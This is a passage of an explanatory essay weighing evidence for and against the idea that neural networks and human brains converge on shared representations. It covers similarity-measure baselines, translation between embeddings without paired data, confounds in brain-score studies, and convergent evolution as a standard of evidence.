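"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The last two reasons are weaker for brains, because the best or simplest solution for a transformer may be impractical or impossible for neurons.

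They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two observations' vectors approaches

$$\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. This compares how often two things occur together with what chance predicts, much like the table of word counts that puts the months in a circle. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences. Networks trained on either will then arrive at the same dot products.

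Real observations lose information. If the caption for both a red car and a blue car is "a car", the language model can't tell the cars apart. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report that more detailed captions improved the match. They also point out that specialised systems may not converge, and that researchers who try to build human-like AI may be causing some of the convergence.

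### Agreement about neighbours but not distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size alone can raise similarity scores. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities in two networks at once. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' activations, with one row for each item and the average row subtracted, then

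$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^{T}Y\|^2}{\|X^{T}X\|\;\|Y^{T}Y\|}.$$

Two unrelated sets of random vectors with $d$ dimensions each have a similarity score of about $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of items. With 1,024 items, the score is about 0.43 for vectors of 768 dimensions and about 0.80 for vectors of 4,096 dimensions. Real activations have correlated dimensions, which lowers this baseline, but wider networks still tend to look more alike. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deeper networks because they have more pairs.

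Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which picture went with which caption and repeating the analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They rescaled the scores so that anything within the usual range for shuffled data counted as zero. The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and their CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

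The models' representations therefore increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. In the terms used for cognitive maps, the models share something more like a graph than a set of coordinates. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds a measure of global structure that doesn't depend on matching distances. It tracks how separate groups of points merge as one links increasingly distant points. On this view, matching distances may be the wrong thing to look for, even across the whole representation.

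Critics also dispute what causes the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones. Among trained models, agreement was strongest in the layers that process the input and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and data rather than a common model of reality. But similarity between untrained networks may largely reflect their shared input, so a fall during training doesn't show that the networks learned nothing in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that every comparison depends on both the networks and the data researchers feed them.

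### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks' geometries are similar enough, it should be possible to translate one network's vectors into the other's without knowing which vectors correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn a text into a single vector. They trained a translator, vec2vec, on vectors that two models had produced from different texts. Training rewarded it for producing vectors that a separate network could not distinguish from real ones, for recovering the original vector after translating it there and back, and for preserving the similarities between texts.

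Geometry alone can determine a translation only if the shape is irregular. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 fits onto a copy of itself in one way, whereas twelve months spaced evenly around a circle fit in 24 ways. Vec2vec's success therefore depends on irregularities that both models share.

The table shows how often the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other candidate. There were 8,192 candidates, or 800 for the tweets. GTE and Stella are both built on BERT, while the models in the other pairs have different foundations. CLIP was trained partly on images.

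| Translation | No translation | Questions and Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| CLIP to Granite | – | 0.72 | – | – |
| GTE to CLIP | – | 0.00 | – | – |

The results for unrelated text models are much better evidence of a shared geometry than a neighbour score of 0.16. But the training texts for both sides of each translation came from the same collection, and the accuracy on medical records shows that the translation doesn't always extend to other material. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues picked the best of several attempts.

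Translation without paired examples doesn't require a shared algorithm either. Researchers had already translated between languages this way using static word embeddings, which are only tables of fixed vectors.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closer to testing function. It studied networks that predict what a camera will see next, using stitching, which passes one network's activations through a simple map into another network. Several pairs of good models could still plan after stitching, although differences in architecture limited the result. When a stitched model works, it shows that the second network can use the first one's information, but not that both networks computed it in the same way.

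*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applied the unpaired approach to brain recordings and recovered a space shared across people without pairing their responses to the same stimuli. People share a body plan and developmental history as well as a world, so the result is evidence of a common human geometry, not of convergence between brains and machines.

### What brain scores measure

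The argument that brains and models converge rests partly on the finding that the features different networks share are also the most brain-like. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, found that vision networks with different architectures and training tasks share a set of dimensions, and that these match human brain activity best. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) reported that language and vision models match the brain better for sentences and images that different models represent similarly.

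These results fit the convergence argument, since quirks of a single network should not match the brain. But almost any language model encodes simple information such as sentence length. If brain activity also depends on length, a feature that encodes length can be universal and match the brain without carrying any information about meaning.

Brain scores measure how well a linear model can predict brain activity from a network's activations. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared the brain scores of 43 language models on three datasets. The best model, GPT-2 XL, accounted for all the explainable variation in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

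Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain*, found a flaw in how such studies divided the data. Researchers had shuffled the sentences first, so the training and test data could contain sentences from the same passage. Brain activity changes slowly, so measurements taken close together are similar whatever the person is reading. A baseline that used only which sentences were close together in time, with no information about their language, predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did.

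Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, repeated the analysis of the three datasets with many more models and methods. They also kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the training data, and tested a second baseline made of word position and word rate. For the passages, this baseline also included static word embeddings. The table shows how much each baseline could explain of the variation that GPT-2 XL explained.

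| Dataset | People | Timing alone, shuffled data | Simple features, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages, fMRI | 10 | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Reading sentences, electrodes | 5 | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Listening to stories, fMRI | 5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

When the data were properly separated, the link between next-word prediction and brain scores disappeared among models that process context. Position and word rate also explained over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. This undermines the earlier suggestion that the transformer's architecture is itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues explain that an untrained network captures both features because its position encoding marks where a sentence is, and summing its activations over a sentence gives a total that grows with the number of words.

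The main reply is that these datasets are unusual. A 2025 review in *Open reviews* accepts the correction but warns against applying it to the whole field. It lists many studies that separated their data properly, and notes that the link between next-word prediction and brain scores also appears in a study with about 100 people and in another where each person heard five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues agree that their conclusions cover only the three datasets. They also note that controlling for position may remove some real language processing, because in the sentence dataset, activity rises from word to word as people build up the meaning.

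The convergence hypothesis makes predictions that researchers can test with better data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three: larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models trained on images as well as text should all match the brain better. The first is a weak test because a larger model usually gives the regression more dimensions to fit with.

### Structure inherited from people

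Language models learn from text written by people who already had maps, calendars and concepts in their heads. A model could therefore resemble the brain because it learned from the brain's output, and the first premise would then hold only for that reason.

Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and brain activity persisted with new similarity measures and fewer dimensions, but occurred only for models trained on human language. These results make it less likely that the correlations are purely an artefact of high-dimensional vectors. The dependence on human language would also be expected if the similarity comes from the training text, although a model trained on something else would have had little chance to learn about the sentences used in the scans, whatever the source of the similarity.

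If the objection is right, models should also resemble people less in areas that people rarely write down. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses GPT-2 XL predicted badly mostly involved social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Training the model further on these subjects improved its predictions. These results fit the idea that text supplies the structure, though a small, old model may simply have learned these subjects poorly.

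Research on colour partly answers the objection. Huh and colleagues built one layout of colours from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and another from language models. Both roughly matched the layout of human colour perception. The photographs contain no descriptions, so this structure doesn't have to come through language. But the photographs still partly reflect human perception, because people chose what to photograph and engineers designed cameras and image formats to suit human eyes.

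The objection barely applies to the networks trained on random Othello games and random taxi routes. A computer generated their data, so no human player or driver had to understand the board or the city to produce a sequence. But these networks provide little evidence about the meanings of words.

Geographical errors could help test what language models inherit from human text. Reno, Nevada, is west of San Diego, but many people think it is east because Nevada is east of California. A model that makes the same mistake may have absorbed it from text, or it may have used the same shortcut of placing a city by its state. Training one model on text and another only on distances between cities would help separate these explanations.

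### One best answer, several mechanisms

Even if all good systems reached the same geometry, they could compute it differently. The sum of 27 and 35 is the same whether it is found by carrying digits or, as in Llama-3.1-8B, by using circular representations of the numbers. Likewise, networks can produce grid-like lattices with or without path integration.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because networks can perform well with different solutions. The transformers trained on shortest taxi routes rarely gave invalid directions despite lacking a reliable street map, and path-integrating networks performed equally well without grid cells. Huh and colleagues could reply that these tasks were too narrow, and that networks facing more demands would have fewer solutions available. TaxiGPT supports this reply, since training on random walks produced a much better map than training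 on shortest routes. But the number of solutions that remain has to be determined by experiment, not inferred from how well the networks perform.

Measures of fit can also favour the wrong mechanism. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used each of twenty vision models to generate artificial human judgements, then fitted all twenty models to each set. The model that had generated the judgements did not always fit them best. Real human judgements would be a harder case, since the right model might not be among the candidates. *Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a stricter standard for vision, under which a brain-like model should match single brain regions and also reproduce how closely the regions resemble one another.

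People and models can also behave similarly without solving problems in the same way. De Varda and colleagues found that people take longer over problems for which reasoning models generate more text, and concluded that the models align closely with human reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that such a correlation doesn't establish a shared cause. Almost any method that works digit by digit takes longer to multiply longer numbers, so people and models can both spend more effort on the same problems because those problems require more steps.

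*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the Platonic hypothesis, much as Shea does, because two models may share an internal structure that does not represent reality. The paper suggests studying how a system uses a representation in its tasks.

### Convergent evolution as a standard

Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor had at most very simple light-sensitive organs. In human eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in octopus eyes they run behind. Lineages can therefore converge on a similar design with different mechanisms. Traits inherited from a common ancestor, such as the bones that human arms share with bat wings,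 are evidence of shared descent rather than convergence.

A comparable claim about brains and networks needs four kinds of evidence.

Brains and language models converge on a solution only if neither got it from the other. This is hard to show for human concepts, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Models with built-in grid codes don't meet the condition, because their designers copied those codes from the brain. Models trained on random games and routes come closest to meeting it.

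Both systems should need the representation to solve similar problems. TaxiGPT and a rat both have to track their position through a series of moves. Predicting the next word and storing an event in the hippocampus have less in common, and evidence from amnesia suggests that people can process sentences without much help from the hippocampus.

Evidence that brains and language models reach the same solution should be more specific than overlapping representations of neighbouring locations, which many mechanisms could produce. Good evidence would be an intervention that works in both systems, such as shifting the represented position by a set distance and changing both the animal's route and the network's output by that distance. Activating place cells and editing TaxiGPT's position are early steps, but nobody has matched the two experiments closely enough to compare their effects.

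**Failure of alternatives.** Dolphins and sharks have similar shapes because almost any other shape would slow them down in water. To make the same argument here, researchers would have to train many kinds of networks on the same problem and find that those with a different representation do worse. So far, some networks have learned to path-integrate without grid cells, which counts against the idea that networks without the grid-cell lattice do worse. A fairer test would include noisy movements, several rooms and a limit on the number of active units. The brain has to cope with all of these, and the lattice may be an advantage only when they occur together.
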